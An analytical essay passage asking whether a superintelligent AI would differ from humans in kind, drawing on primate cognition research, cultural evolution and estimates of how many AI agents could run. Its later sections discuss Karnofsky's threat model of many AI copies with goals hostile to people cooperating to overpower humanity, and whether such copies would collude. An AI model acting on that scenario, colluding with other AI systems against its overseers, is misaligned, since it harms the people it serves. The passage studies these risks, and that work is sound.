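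Another weakness in the argument is that people can acquire something like dedicated machinery through practice. Writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for evolution to have given us special circuits for reading, yet literate adults read words at a glance. Strong chess players notice threats without searching for them, and Yudkowsky himself asked whether the former world champion Garry Kasparov has a sense for chess. So Bostrom exaggerates, at least for experts, when he describes our thinking about modern fields as clumsy and general-purpose. But expertise takes years to acquire, and nobody acquires it in every field. A digital mind could have the machinery for every field at once, and could copy it in the time it takes to copy a file.

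### A calculator for everything

Arithmetic is the clearest case of a machine being better equipped than people for a task. Most people need all their concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper takes a hundred small multiplications and a lot of adding, and we often make a mistake, while a calculator gives the right answer at once.

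Suppose a mind had this kind of advantage over us in every field. It might notice a weak joint in the drawings for an aircraft, or an error in a million lines of code, as easily as we notice that a picture is hanging crooked. It could also combine several of these abilities, and see that the joint is weak because a supplier changed the alloy to meet the terms of a contract. A human team might need months of meetings between engineers, buyers and lawyers to find the same connection.

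Hardly anyone thinks a calculator has a higher kind of mind. We know what multiplication is and can check any answer with enough paper. Arithmetic is unusually easy to check because every calculation breaks down into small steps with clear rules. If a machine recommended that a company abandon its best-selling product, there might be no such steps to check. We could ask for its reasons, but if the judgement rested on ten thousand small considerations, any explanation short enough to read would leave most of them out. We might have to wait years to learn whether the recommendation was right.

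### From the mouse to Einstein

Yudkowsky often used a drawing to explain why he expected a large gap. His 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* describes two versions. The first is a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other, which is how intelligence looks in everyday life because we deal only with other people. The second starts with a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, and continues a long way to the right. An AI moving along this line would pass from the idiot to Einstein in a short step, and there would be no reason for its progress to stop there.

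He puts the two men close together because their brains have the same parts, such as a prefrontal cortex and a hippocampus, and differ only in what he calls "engine tweaks". Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein should be far to the right.

They may have been measuring different things. Yudkowsky measures distances between brain designs, and two brains with nearly the same design can differ enormously in what they achieve. Bostrom's remark about Proust and the hack writers relies on this.

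Hofstadter's version is not much more reassuring, though. If small accidental differences between brains can produce an Einstein, engineers who deliberately change the design might go much further. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015), from the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, makes this point against Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who had reviewed Bostrom's book. Davis thought we know too little about what separates Einstein from the village idiot to say how hard it would be to go beyond Einstein. He is right, but this also means we can't be confident that it would be hard.

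The LessWrong post *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI*, from April 2025, concludes that people and AI can't share a one-dimensional scale. It says that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 401 words when asked for exactly 269, yet could write computer programs and speak dozens of languages, a combination that no human upbringing would produce. A reader added that even a chimpanzee is hard to place on such a scale, since it would probably beat an athletic man at choosing a route through the trees.

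Some readers defended the model. One pointed out that most people couldn't speak aloud for exactly 269 words without counting, and that language models process text in chunks that don't correspond to words. Others thought such failures wouldn't last. OpenAI released its o3 model the day after the post, and a reader who gave it the same task got exactly 269 words. Another expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years, so that a single line would describe the long-run change well enough. The post's writer replied that a single line would still be the wrong picture then.

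Ranking intelligence on a single line works when an AI is behind people in nearly every ability or ahead of them in all of them. It fails in between, where AI still was in August 2026, ahead of experts on science questions and behind them on visual puzzles. Drawings of the line mislead most where the AI passes the human mark, because that doesn't happen on a single day. But Yudkowsky's conclusion doesn't depend on that point. He argued that there is a great deal of room beyond Einstein, and there could be as much room in many separate directions as along one line.

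### Keeping the gap without the scale

By 2025 Yudkowsky had explicitly given up the single scale. In If Anyone Builds It, he and Soares grant that more computing power won't always produce a smarter AI, that a smarter AI won't always be more powerful, and that progress can meet bottlenecks. They deny only that progress will happen to stop near the human level. They argue that the limits on our brains come from biology and don't apply to machines, and that human intelligence put people on the Moon despite its many limitations.

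This is a good reason not to expect AI to stop at our level, but an AI could go far beyond it without differing from us in kind. Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on the comparison with chimpanzees to argue for a difference in kind. They also say that strong superiority in one or two respects might be enough for a decisive advantage, and give the Spanish conquistadors as an example. But the conquistadors had the same kind of brain as the people they conquered, so this example instead supports Karnofsky's view that an AI could overpower us without thinking in a better way.

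Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on the single scale either. He uses it for simplicity, and MIRI quotes his note that a mind's abilities could instead be represented as a surface in a many-dimensional space. He also remarks that we would learn nothing about what a future AI could do from knowing it had an IQ of 6,455, since the AI might merely contain programs for answering test questions.

The philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument, in which each machine designs a better one, in terms of programming ability instead of intelligence. Other abilities would improve too, as long as they tend to go with programming ability. MIRI prefers this version, which shows that the argument depends on the abilities rising together. Burnham's "Claudiness" analysis found that benchmark scores so far can't settle whether they do so by nature or because developers invest in each one.

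### Whether it is all just speed

Davis objects to superintelligence through speed on the grounds that "all that running faster does is to save you time". A slower mind could eventually do the same things. MIRI answers that saved time matters a great deal, since researchers who thought a million times faster than we do would get through about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 in a day. This is a fair reply if we are worried about power, but by making it MIRI concedes that the difference is one of speed.

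The same objection applies to most of Bostrom's list. Larger storage adds memory, copying adds workers, and shared goals and memories help those workers cooperate. The ability to edit a mind is a way to improve it, but we can't infer from it what the improvements would be. Only the dedicated machinery seems different, and a critic can say that it too is merely speed, since a person could in theory work through its steps on paper.

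The two Fibonacci programs show what is wrong with this reply. To find the 30th number, the first program does 28 additions and the second does 832,039, because it recalculates the same numbers many times. If we ran the second program a million times faster, it would finish first. But for the 60th number, the first program does 58 additions and the second about 1.5 trillion, so even at a million times the speed, the second takes some 27,000 times as long. Whatever fixed speed advantage we give the second program, it is slower beyond some point in the sequence. A better method is therefore not equivalent to any fixed increase in speed, and a better way of thinking might not be either.

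Real programs have improved in this way. Computers solved a standard production-planning problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, according to a report by the US president's advisers, cited by Sotala. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better methods for a factor of about 43,000.

So the case for quality survives the objection, but it supports a gap only in practice, not in principle. The gap might be so large that all the people who will ever live couldn't close it by working longer, as with the plan that involved 200 decisions. Bostrom says only that some problems are beyond the other forms of superintelligence "for all practical purposes", and he acknowledges in a note that people could solve any computable problem by following a computer's steps, however slowly.

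The argument gives some support to the idea of a gap in understanding. Someone with amusia could measure every note of a song with an electronic tuner and correctly mark where the melody repeats, but no explanation would make them hear the melody. We might be in the same position with a mind that had a sense for programs or strategies. We could use its conclusions and check some of them without seeing what made them obvious to it. But a person with amusia can still understand what a melody is, and can follow a proof about musical scales as well as anyone else.

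## What the difference between people and chimpanzees shows

No machine yet surpasses us in every ability, so people who expect a much more capable AI to differ from us in kind argue from the gap between us and chimpanzees. Our ancestors separated from theirs about six million years ago. People have since landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees. Whether the comparison supports them depends on what caused the gap. If human brains are better all round, a machine that is better than a brain might leave us behind in the same way. But if our power comes mainly from knowledge built up over many generations, a better brain might achieve much less by itself.

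### Children and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested whether people are better than apes at everything or only at some things. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans from sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia, and to 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not started school. Ten tasks concerned the physical world and six concerned other minds. If people simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by about the same margin on both.

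| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Following a reward as containers change places | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using a noise to find hidden food | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution that someone has shown | 86% | 10% | 7% |
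| Gesturing to get hidden food | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks but much better on the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people are born with special skills for learning from others, and that these skills let them acquire their other abilities.

The tie on physical tasks depends on how the tasks are weighted. The stick task makes up a quarter of the average for the four cause-and-effect tasks, although each participant tried it only once. Without it, the children lead by 80 to 63 on cause and effect and by 73 to 67 on the physical tasks overall. Herrmann and colleagues noticed that the children did better wherever they had to judge a cause without handling a tool. They suggest that the distinctive human skill might be understanding hidden causes of any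 kind, including other people's thoughts.

The battery may also be too coarse to detect important differences. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 macaques and baboons. These monkeys have much smaller brains than apes but scored about as well as the apes had. Ravens did too, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. If ravens can match chimpanzees on these tests, we can learn little from a tie between chimpanzees and children. The children's social lead is better evidence because it is so large. Herrmann and colleagues report that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, it made no significant difference whether the apes dealt with people or with other apes, which weakens the objection that the apes were at a disadvantage because they had to learn from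 another species.

Two-year-olds are also still developing. In another test, a peanut lies in a tube too narrow for a hand and can be reached by adding water until it floats to the top. When the tube already held a little water, 5 of 21 chimpanzees (24 per cent) solved the problem by spitting into it. Children had a jug, and 17 per cent of four-year-olds, 50 per cent of six-year-olds and 75 per cent of eight-year-olds succeeded. Each age group had only 12 children, but people clearly pull ahead on physical problems as they grow up. The test can't separate the effect of brain growth from that of four more years among other people.

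Even apes are hard to rank on one scale. The Brighter Side of News' *Great apes show mental differences that do not follow human rules* describes a study in which 48 apes of four species did six tasks ten times over a year and a half. Every species had strong and weak performers on every task, and the differences between individuals were mostly stable, but the scores did not show a clear general factor like the human one. The researchers could have missed a weak general factor because they tested so few animals and some tasks were unreliable.

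Herrmann and colleagues' result suggests that a lead in only some abilities can be enough to produce a much broader lead later. A chimpanzee is better than a toddler at using a stick, but the toddler copies other people and may be studying calculus fifteen years later. If an AI had an ability that let it acquire most others, we could easily miss it by looking only at an average over benchmarks.

### Ayumu's memory

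Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University, is the usual example of an ape that beats people at a mental task. Inoue and Matsuzawa, in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, taught him the order of the numerals 1 to 9 on a touch screen. In the test, five numerals appeared in random places, white squares soon covered them, and he had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. He got about 79 per cent right when the numerals stayed up for only 210 milliseconds, too briefly to look around the screen. Nine university students did much worse at that speed, and the claim that chimpanzees have better *working memory* (the information we hold in mind while using it) than people spread widely.

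But Ayumu had practised for many sessions, and each student had only one. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people matched his accuracy after practising. Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two students on 15,000 trials with the numerals on screen for 650 milliseconds. By the end they got 98 and 100 per cent right, and they also beat Ayumu at 210 milliseconds, with hardly any practice at that speed.

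In *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (2022), Read, Manrique and Walker doubt that the task measures working memory. From other experiments, they estimate that chimpanzees can hold two items in mind, give or take one, compared with about seven for adult humans. They are sceptical of studies that suggest a higher figure for chimpanzees, such as one from 2019 that compared the best chimpanzees with average children.

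A difference in how many things an animal can hold in mind could produce a difference in kind. Cracking a nut takes an anvil, a nut and a hammer. At Bossou in Guinea, where chimpanzees use loose stones for both anvil and hammer, about a quarter of them never learn. In the Taï forest in Ivory Coast, where exposed tree roots serve as anvils, all of them learn. Read and colleagues think that the chimpanzees who fail can hold only two things in mind, and that a fixed root leaves them only two to remember. The two forests may differ in other ways, but if this explanation is right, room for one more item could let an animal do a task it otherwise could not.

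### The case for a difference in kind

Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that he was wrong. They accept that animals learn about relations they can perceive, such as one object looking like another, but they think only people reason about relations between relations. A preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its kennel, although a bird looks nothing like a dog. They think this ability underlies many other distinctively human abilities, including grammar and our understanding of hidden causes and other people's thoughts.

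Some animals seem to pass a test of this ability. The animal sees two identical objects, AA, and has to choose BB over CD. If it sees two different objects, EF, it has to choose GH over JJ. Baboons can learn to do this with displays of 16 icons that are all alike or all different. Penn and colleagues think the baboons are judging only how varied each display looks. *Entropy*, a standard measure of variety, is log₂ *n* for *n* different icons. It is 4 for sixteen different icons, 1 for two different icons, and 0 for any number of identical icons. So if the baboons are judging variety, two different icons should be much harder to tell from "same" than 16 are, while two identical icons should look as uniform as 16.

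Joël Fagot and colleagues found this when they tested two baboons and two people. The baboons fell to chance when the icons were different but did as well as before when the icons were the same. The people's performance hardly changed, which suggests that their concept of sameness didn't depend on how varied the display looked.

Penn and colleagues think language alone can't explain the human ability. They cite a man whose brain damage left him unable to produce or understand sentences, but who still managed his family's finances and passed tests of reasoning about causes and about other people's beliefs. Decades of language training have not given any animal a command of grammar, so something about human brains must have let people learn language.

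Penn and colleagues describe the human mind as a better approximation to a *physical symbol system* than the chimpanzee mind. Such a system combines symbols by rules that work whatever the symbols stand for. One such rule is that if *x* is the mother of *y*, and *y* is the mother of *z*, then *x* is a grandmother of *z*. An ordinary computer is a physical symbol system, and with enough memory it can compute anything that any other computer can. So if this is what separates us from chimpanzees, an AI could still handle far more relations at once than we can and make fewer mistakes, but it would have no higher kind of system to move up to.

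### The case for a difference in degree

Darwin called the difference "enormous" and "immense" in a passage that Penn (2011) quotes in *why are we so odd*. Most commentators who replied to Penn and colleagues sided with Darwin, as Bownds (2008) notes in *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds*, and some pointed to flexible reasoning about relations in dolphins and birds.

Two recent studies have also weakened the case for a sharp break. SciTechDaily's *Psychologists Discover That Chimps Can Think Rationally, Like Humans* (2025) reports an experiment in Uganda in which chimpanzees chose between two boxes after seeing a clue about which held food. Many switched when they got a stronger clue pointing to the other box. The researchers used computer models to rule out simpler explanations, such as always following the latest clue. According to *Chimps can reason and rethink their choices,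 just like humans*, the animals also changed their choice when food they had seen through a window turned out to be a picture. This is close to what Penn and colleagues say animals can't do, because the picture was evidence about the value of earlier evidence. Emily Sanford, one of the researchers, called the difference between chimpanzees and people "more like a continuum".

The other study involved Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned to communicate with symbols. WXXI News' *An ape, a tea party — and the ability to imagine* (2026) describes how researchers pretended to pour juice into two empty cups, pretended to empty one of them, and asked him where the juice was. He pointed to the right cup about 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Keeping track of juice that doesn't exist is a kind of reasoning about something unobservable. But Kanzi was one animal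 with exceptional training, and many children of three or four would find the game easy.

A gap can also look like a difference in kind because the species in between are extinct. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (Suddendorf, 2008) makes this point in reply to Penn and colleagues. Several human-like species once had abilities between those of apes and ours. If they had survived, we might see only small differences from one species to the next, with no clear point between chimpanzees and people where the kind of mind changed.

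Neuron counts support this view. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel dissolves brain tissue into a uniform liquid and counts the cell nuclei in a sample. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, which does most of our thinking. Among primates, brain weight rises roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, and we have about as many as expected for a primate with a 1.5-kilogram brain. She estimates that a chimpanzee's cortex has about 6 billion. An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as ours, but its cortex has fewer than 6 billion. On her account, we have an ordinary primate brain made larger, with more neurons in the cortex than any other animal.

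In 2014 another team estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, which is more than twice as many as humans have. She disputes the figure, but if it is right, a large number of neurons is not enough to produce science.

This account of the gap gives the most support to people who expect another gap like it. If less than three times as many cortical neurons took our ancestors from fishing for termites with sticks to building spacecraft, scaling up the same kind of machinery might produce something equally surprising, and engineers can enlarge a computer far more than threefold. But we can't infer from it how much enlargement would be needed, or whether there is another threshold to reach.

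### Knowledge that builds up

Chimpanzees also learn from each other. Hernandez-Aguilar (2026), in *Savanna chimpanzee tool and fruit transfers facilitate the transmission of technological behaviours*, analysed 15 hours of film from Senegal and found 33 cases of one chimpanzee getting a tool from another, mostly a young one from its mother. The giver then used tools less and the receiver used them more, so Hernandez-Aguilar counts these transfers as a form of teaching. Yarbrough (2026) reports in *Adolescent Chimpanzees Learn to Feed and Groom by Watching Others* that adolescents in Uganda, especially females, closely watch how others groom. But chimpanzees hardly ever improve on what they learn, whereas people have added to each other's inventions for thousands of generations.

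Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, thinks this accumulation explains most of our success. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) he describes how the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people lived well there, partly on a fern called nardoo. Burke and Wills ate it too, but they didn't know all the steps for removing its poison. They grew weaker although they had plenty to eat, and died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

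Whole groups can lose knowledge as well. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Inuit in north-west Greenland, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows. They had neither for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them to make both.

Henrich and others think culture also explains why our brains tripled in size. The more there was to learn from others, the more useful a large brain became, and larger brains made it possible to learn more. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner* contrasts this with the older idea that brains grew because our ancestors needed to outwit one another. Orangutans provide some support for the cultural view. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) found that zoo orangutans from Sumatra, whose wild relatives are sociable, solved problems better than those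 from the more solitary Bornean species. This suggests that a social life can favour the evolution of cleverer individuals.

Bostrom replies in *Superintelligence* that culture can't be the main explanation. Hunter-gatherer bands isolated from modern civilisation still talk, plan and make complicated tools, which no group of chimpanzees does. He admits in a note that this evidence is hard to interpret, because even an isolated band inherits what many earlier generations learned.

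The Greenland Inuit are evidence that both culture and the brain matter. They had human brains but did not reinvent the kayak in forty years, so culture matters a great deal. But they learned to build kayaks once someone showed them, and no ape that has lived among people has learned anything comparable. Culture probably explains most of the difference between Stone Age people and us, while something in the brain explains why people can accumulate culture and chimpanzees can't.

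On this account, an AI with a better brain than ours but no access to human knowledge would be about as helpless as Burke and Wills. Current models instead have the advantage of human knowledge, since they learn from a large share of everything people have written. To pull far ahead of us, they would have to add to that knowledge much faster than we do. Whether they could depends at least as much on their number and how well they share what they learn as on how clever each one is.

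### Whether the step can happen twice

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, uses the cultural account to argue that the comparison with chimpanzees misleads us about AI. He repeats the claim that chimpanzees have better working memory, which the later experiments on Ayumu's task undermine, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He mainly argues that two steps separate people from chimpanzees, one from no symbolic language to a language that can express science, and the other from no cumulative technology to a great deal of it. Each step can happen only once. An AI can only slightly improve on things we already do very accurately, such as predicting the motion of the planets.

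He adds that abstract thought lets us understand other minds in a way no chimpanzee can. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, not because we are so far above them. The writer Ramez Naam says he could use physics to work out the limits of a computer built around a star, and game theory to describe the competition within it.

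Vinding also objects to Yudkowsky's drawing, which puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side. Chess ratings run from about 300 for a young beginner to 2,882, the highest any person has reached, and he cites estimates of about 3,600 for perfect play. The range among people is more than three times as wide as the gap between the best person and perfect play. This is a good reason to doubt that people are always close together in ability, though chess is a small game with fixed rules, and other fields may leave more room to surpass the best people.

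The best answer to Vinding is that his argument would have worked equally well in the past. A Babylonian scribe could have said that the step from no writing to writing happens only once. The scribe would have been right, but calculus and experimental science were still to come. Vinding might say that these merely extended what language had begun. But if so, extensions took us from clay tablets to nuclear weapons, and a side that far behind is in serious trouble even if it does not differ in kind from the other.

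Understanding a mind in general terms is also different from predicting what it will do. An economist who knows that a company wants to cut costs still can't tell what it will invent. Naam could calculate how much his star-sized computer can compute without knowing what it is planning.

Vinding is right, though, that people facing a much more capable AI would not be in the position of chimpanzees, because we could ask it to explain itself, write down the answer and study it for years. A closer comparison may be with the peoples the conquistadors defeated, who had the same kind of brain as their conquerors.

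## The case that speed and copies are enough

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could overpower humanity without thinking any better than people do. Earlier warnings mostly concerned an AI with abilities far beyond ours. Karnofsky takes those warnings seriously, but he asks what would happen if AIs could do only what a person working remotely from a computer can do. One such AI running fast would be Vinge's weak superhumanity, and many of them together would be Bostrom's collective superintelligence. Karnofsky's answer depends on how many such AIs there would be.

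### From one training run to 300 million workers

Training a large AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company with enough computers to train a model can then use them to run a great many copies.

Karnofsky supposes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 3.15 × 10²¹ per year. The computation used for training would then be enough to run about 317 million copies for a year. This is more than a thousand times the staff of Google and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky adds that the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so their number might soon reach billions.

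Karnofsky based his inputs on a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague at Open Philanthropy, who estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by comparing computers with brains. His figure for running a copy is a tenth of her central estimate, and his figure for training is ten times what she expected to be available in 2036. The number of copies depends only on the ratio of training computation to the computation needed to run a copy. If running a copy took 10¹⁵ operations per second, there would be 32 million copies, and if training also took 10³² operations, there would be more than three billion. He says Cotra's central assumptions would give more copies than his own.

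He concludes that if AIs with human skills had goals that conflicted with ours, acted together, and were about as numerous as we are, civilisation would be in danger. He compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to defeat us over the internet. He discusses why AIs might have such goals in other posts.

### What an agent costs to run in 2026

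The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 1/2,000 of what Karnofsky assumed. By his method, that much computation would run about 160,000 copies for a year. But AI companies now own many more chips than any single training run has used, so it is more useful to ask how many copies all those chips could run.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents, meaning continuously running sessions of a model, could run on the chips that manufacturers can make from 2025 to 2027. They estimated the number of chips from projected shipments of the fast memory that limits chip production, then multiplied it by the number of agents each chip could run at once. Agents using the best current models could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Since an agent works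 168 hours a week and an employee about 40, this is roughly 33 to 167 million agents. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

Karnofsky's 300 million copies therefore no longer seem far-fetched, and the hardware to run them may exist nearly a decade before the date he assumed. But the models can't yet do everything a remote worker can. The chips' owners also have to choose between quantity and quality, because the same hardware can run 11 to 57 times as many copies of the cheaper model as of the best ones.

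An hour of a top agent's time costs about as much as many professionals earn in an hour, although the agent may get much more done. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of this computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in between $2.6 and $5.3 trillion a year. Those figures work out to somewhere between $9 and $90 an hour for each agent. But Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold each year, so a $50 hour might cost less than $6 a year later.

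The number of agents that the world's chips can run is also growing quickly. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates the growth for all AI chips sold up to mid-2026. At that rate, capacity would double every five and a half months, whereas the human population grows by less than 1 per cent a year. Raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold over the same period. The rest of the gain came from new chips that are much better than older ones at handling the long contexts agents need.

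According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the estimate, Epoch expects growth in total AI chip capacity to slow. Nvidia's latest generation of chips multiplied capacity per chip by eight, and the next should multiply it by about 2.2. When Epoch checked its calculations against a real model, the chips delivered about half the expected output.

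### Whether the copies would act together

Karnofsky's argument assumes that the AIs cooperate against people. Copies of one model might do so easily, since they have the same training and so probably the same dispositions, but rival companies train different models. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2022 that developers can prevent collusion more easily than many people suppose, because they can train systems differently, restrict communication between them, and use some to check the others.

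Karnofsky considers a version of this objection, that many companies and governments with their own AIs would balance each other. He replies that a balance of power doesn't help if the AIs have different goals from people and are willing to work together. This is true, but Drexler disputes the assumption behind it. People also control the buildings and electricity that the copies need. Karnofsky concedes that this would make things harder for the AIs but doubts that it would stop them, though he calls his reasons speculative.

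A large workforce also needs organising. If a company hired a million people tomorrow, its managers would not know what to ask most of them to do, and many of the new staff would get in each other's way. Much of a country's power comes from mines, factories and power stations, where hundreds of millions of extra desk workers would help only gradually.

The larger population doesn't always win. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men, although Atahualpa had an army of many thousands nearby. The Spanish had steel weapons, horses and surprise, and they later gained local allies. So Karnofsky's comparison of population sizes can't settle who would win. But AIs could have both larger numbers and better technology, which would be worse for us than either alone.

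### Counting experts and hours

In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a measure of AI capability in which a system is a *t-AGI* if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-second AGI would have to beat experts at things they do at a glance, such as recognising an object. A one-hour AGI would have to beat them at problem sets, and a one-month AGI at large projects, such as writing a big software application.

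Ngo then added the number of experts, so a *(t, n)-AGI* beats *n* experts who work together for time *t*. He suggested that superintelligence means roughly a (one year, eight billion)-AGI, which could outperform all of humanity working together on a task for a year.

This definition lets us compare speed, numbers and quality. A fast human-like mind, a large group of copies and a single brilliant mind could each do what a thousand experts do in a year, and Ngo would give them the same rating. Time and the number of people are also ratio scales, unlike IQ. The definition can also describe a gap in principle, which exists if people could not match the AI however large *t* and *n* were.

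Measuring an AI by how many experts it matches, and for how long they work, doesn't put all AIs in order. Suppose one AI matches 1,000 experts working for a week and another matches 20 experts working for a year. Both groups put in about 1,000 weeks of work. The first AI would probably be better at reviewing 1,000 contracts, and the second at a problem that takes months to understand, so neither is ahead overall. Like any single score, "most cognitive tasks" also depends on an unstated choice of how much weight to give each task.

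METR's time horizon is the closest thing to a measurement of *t*, though only for one expert and mainly for software tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in February and March 2026 the best public models had a horizon of about 12 hours (uncertainty range 5 to 61 hours) at the usual 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was only about an hour and a half. Ngo's standard is harder to meet because it covers most kinds of mental work and requires the AI to outperform most experts.

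### Work that has to wait

If 5 per cent of a job consists of steps that have to happen one after another, no number of copies can finish the job more than 20 times faster than one copy. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point about computers in 1967. If a proportion *s* of the work is sequential and *N* workers share the rest equally, the speed-up is

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

Suppose a job takes one worker 100 days, and 5 of those days are work that must be done in sequence. With 10 copies, the other 95 days of work take 9.5 days, so the job takes 14.5 days, which is about 6.9 times faster. With 300 million copies, those 95 days of work take almost no time, but the job still takes 5 days.

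Copies could get round this limit by thinking faster or by taking on more jobs at once. If each copy worked ten times as fast, the 5 days would become half a day, and the job would be done 200 times faster than by one ordinary worker. At ordinary speed, three hundred million copies would still need at least 5 days to finish one job, but they could work on a million jobs at once, with 300 copies on each. So the limit matters most in a race to finish a single project, and much less for the general output of an economy.

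### Copies that make the same mistakes

People often make better decisions by averaging several opinions, because one person's mistakes partly cancel another's. This works poorly if everyone makes the same mistakes. Suppose each of *N* copies estimates some quantity, the errors all have the same variance, and the errors of any two copies correlate at *r*. The variance of the average, as a share of the variance of one copy's error, is

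*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*

When errors are independent, their correlation *r* is zero and 100 copies cut the variance to 1 per cent. At a correlation of 0.5, two copies cut it to 75 per cent, and no number of copies can cut it below half, the level that two independent estimators would reach. The typical error, the square root of the variance, therefore falls by at most 29 per cent.

| Copies | Speed-up if 5% of the work is sequential | Error variance left if errors are independent | Error variance left if errors correlate at 0.5 |
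|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 10% | 55% |
| 100 | 16.8 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 0.01% | 50.0% |

Copies of one model learned from the same text in the same way, so we should expect their errors to correlate. Even models from different companies make similar mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With three wrong options, chance would give 33 per cent. Human experts also share mistakes because they read the same textbooks, but eight billion people with different lives are probably more varied than eight billion copies of one program.

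### Experiments that don't speed up

A faster mind doesn't make bacteria divide faster or shorten a mouse's pregnancy, which lasts about 20 days. If a research project is half thinking and half waiting for results, infinitely fast thinking only makes it twice as fast.

Research on AI itself has the same problem, because testing an idea usually means training a model, and that takes chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

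progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment computing^0.45

In this formula, doubling both labour and computing doubles the rate of progress. Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling progress with labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour. A thousand times the labour gives about 45 times the progress. More labour always helps, though by less and less. If every idea instead needed a fixed amount of computing to test, extra researchers would be useless once all the chips were in use.

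When choosing which ideas to test, better judgement is more valuable than more researchers. A researcher who can tell in advance which nine of ten ideas will fail needs to test only one, while a thousand average researchers without this ability have to test all ten.

### Fifty thousand players against one

Chess is a good test of whether numbers can make up for skill, because both are easy to measure. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Each side had about a day per move, and his opponents chose their moves by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into any other game.

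Kasparov's rating was 2,851. A club player rated 1,500 would expect to score about one point in 2,400 games against him, so the World played far better than its typical member. Its size was only part of the reason. Four young experts published suggestions for each move, and one of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, organised much of the analysis. Players also used chess programs. The crowd contributed mainly by examining many lines of play in parallel and recognising good suggestions.

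In 2025 more than 143,000 people on Chess.com did better, holding Magnus Carlsen to a draw. They played a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, which makes memorised openings less useful. A large, well-organised crowd can match the best player in the world when it has a day to think about each move. By Ngo's measure, Kasparov would rank slightly above 50,000 people at chess and Carlsen about level with 143,000, though the measure is based on numbers of experts and the crowds were mostly amateurs.

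### Faster chess programs and better ones

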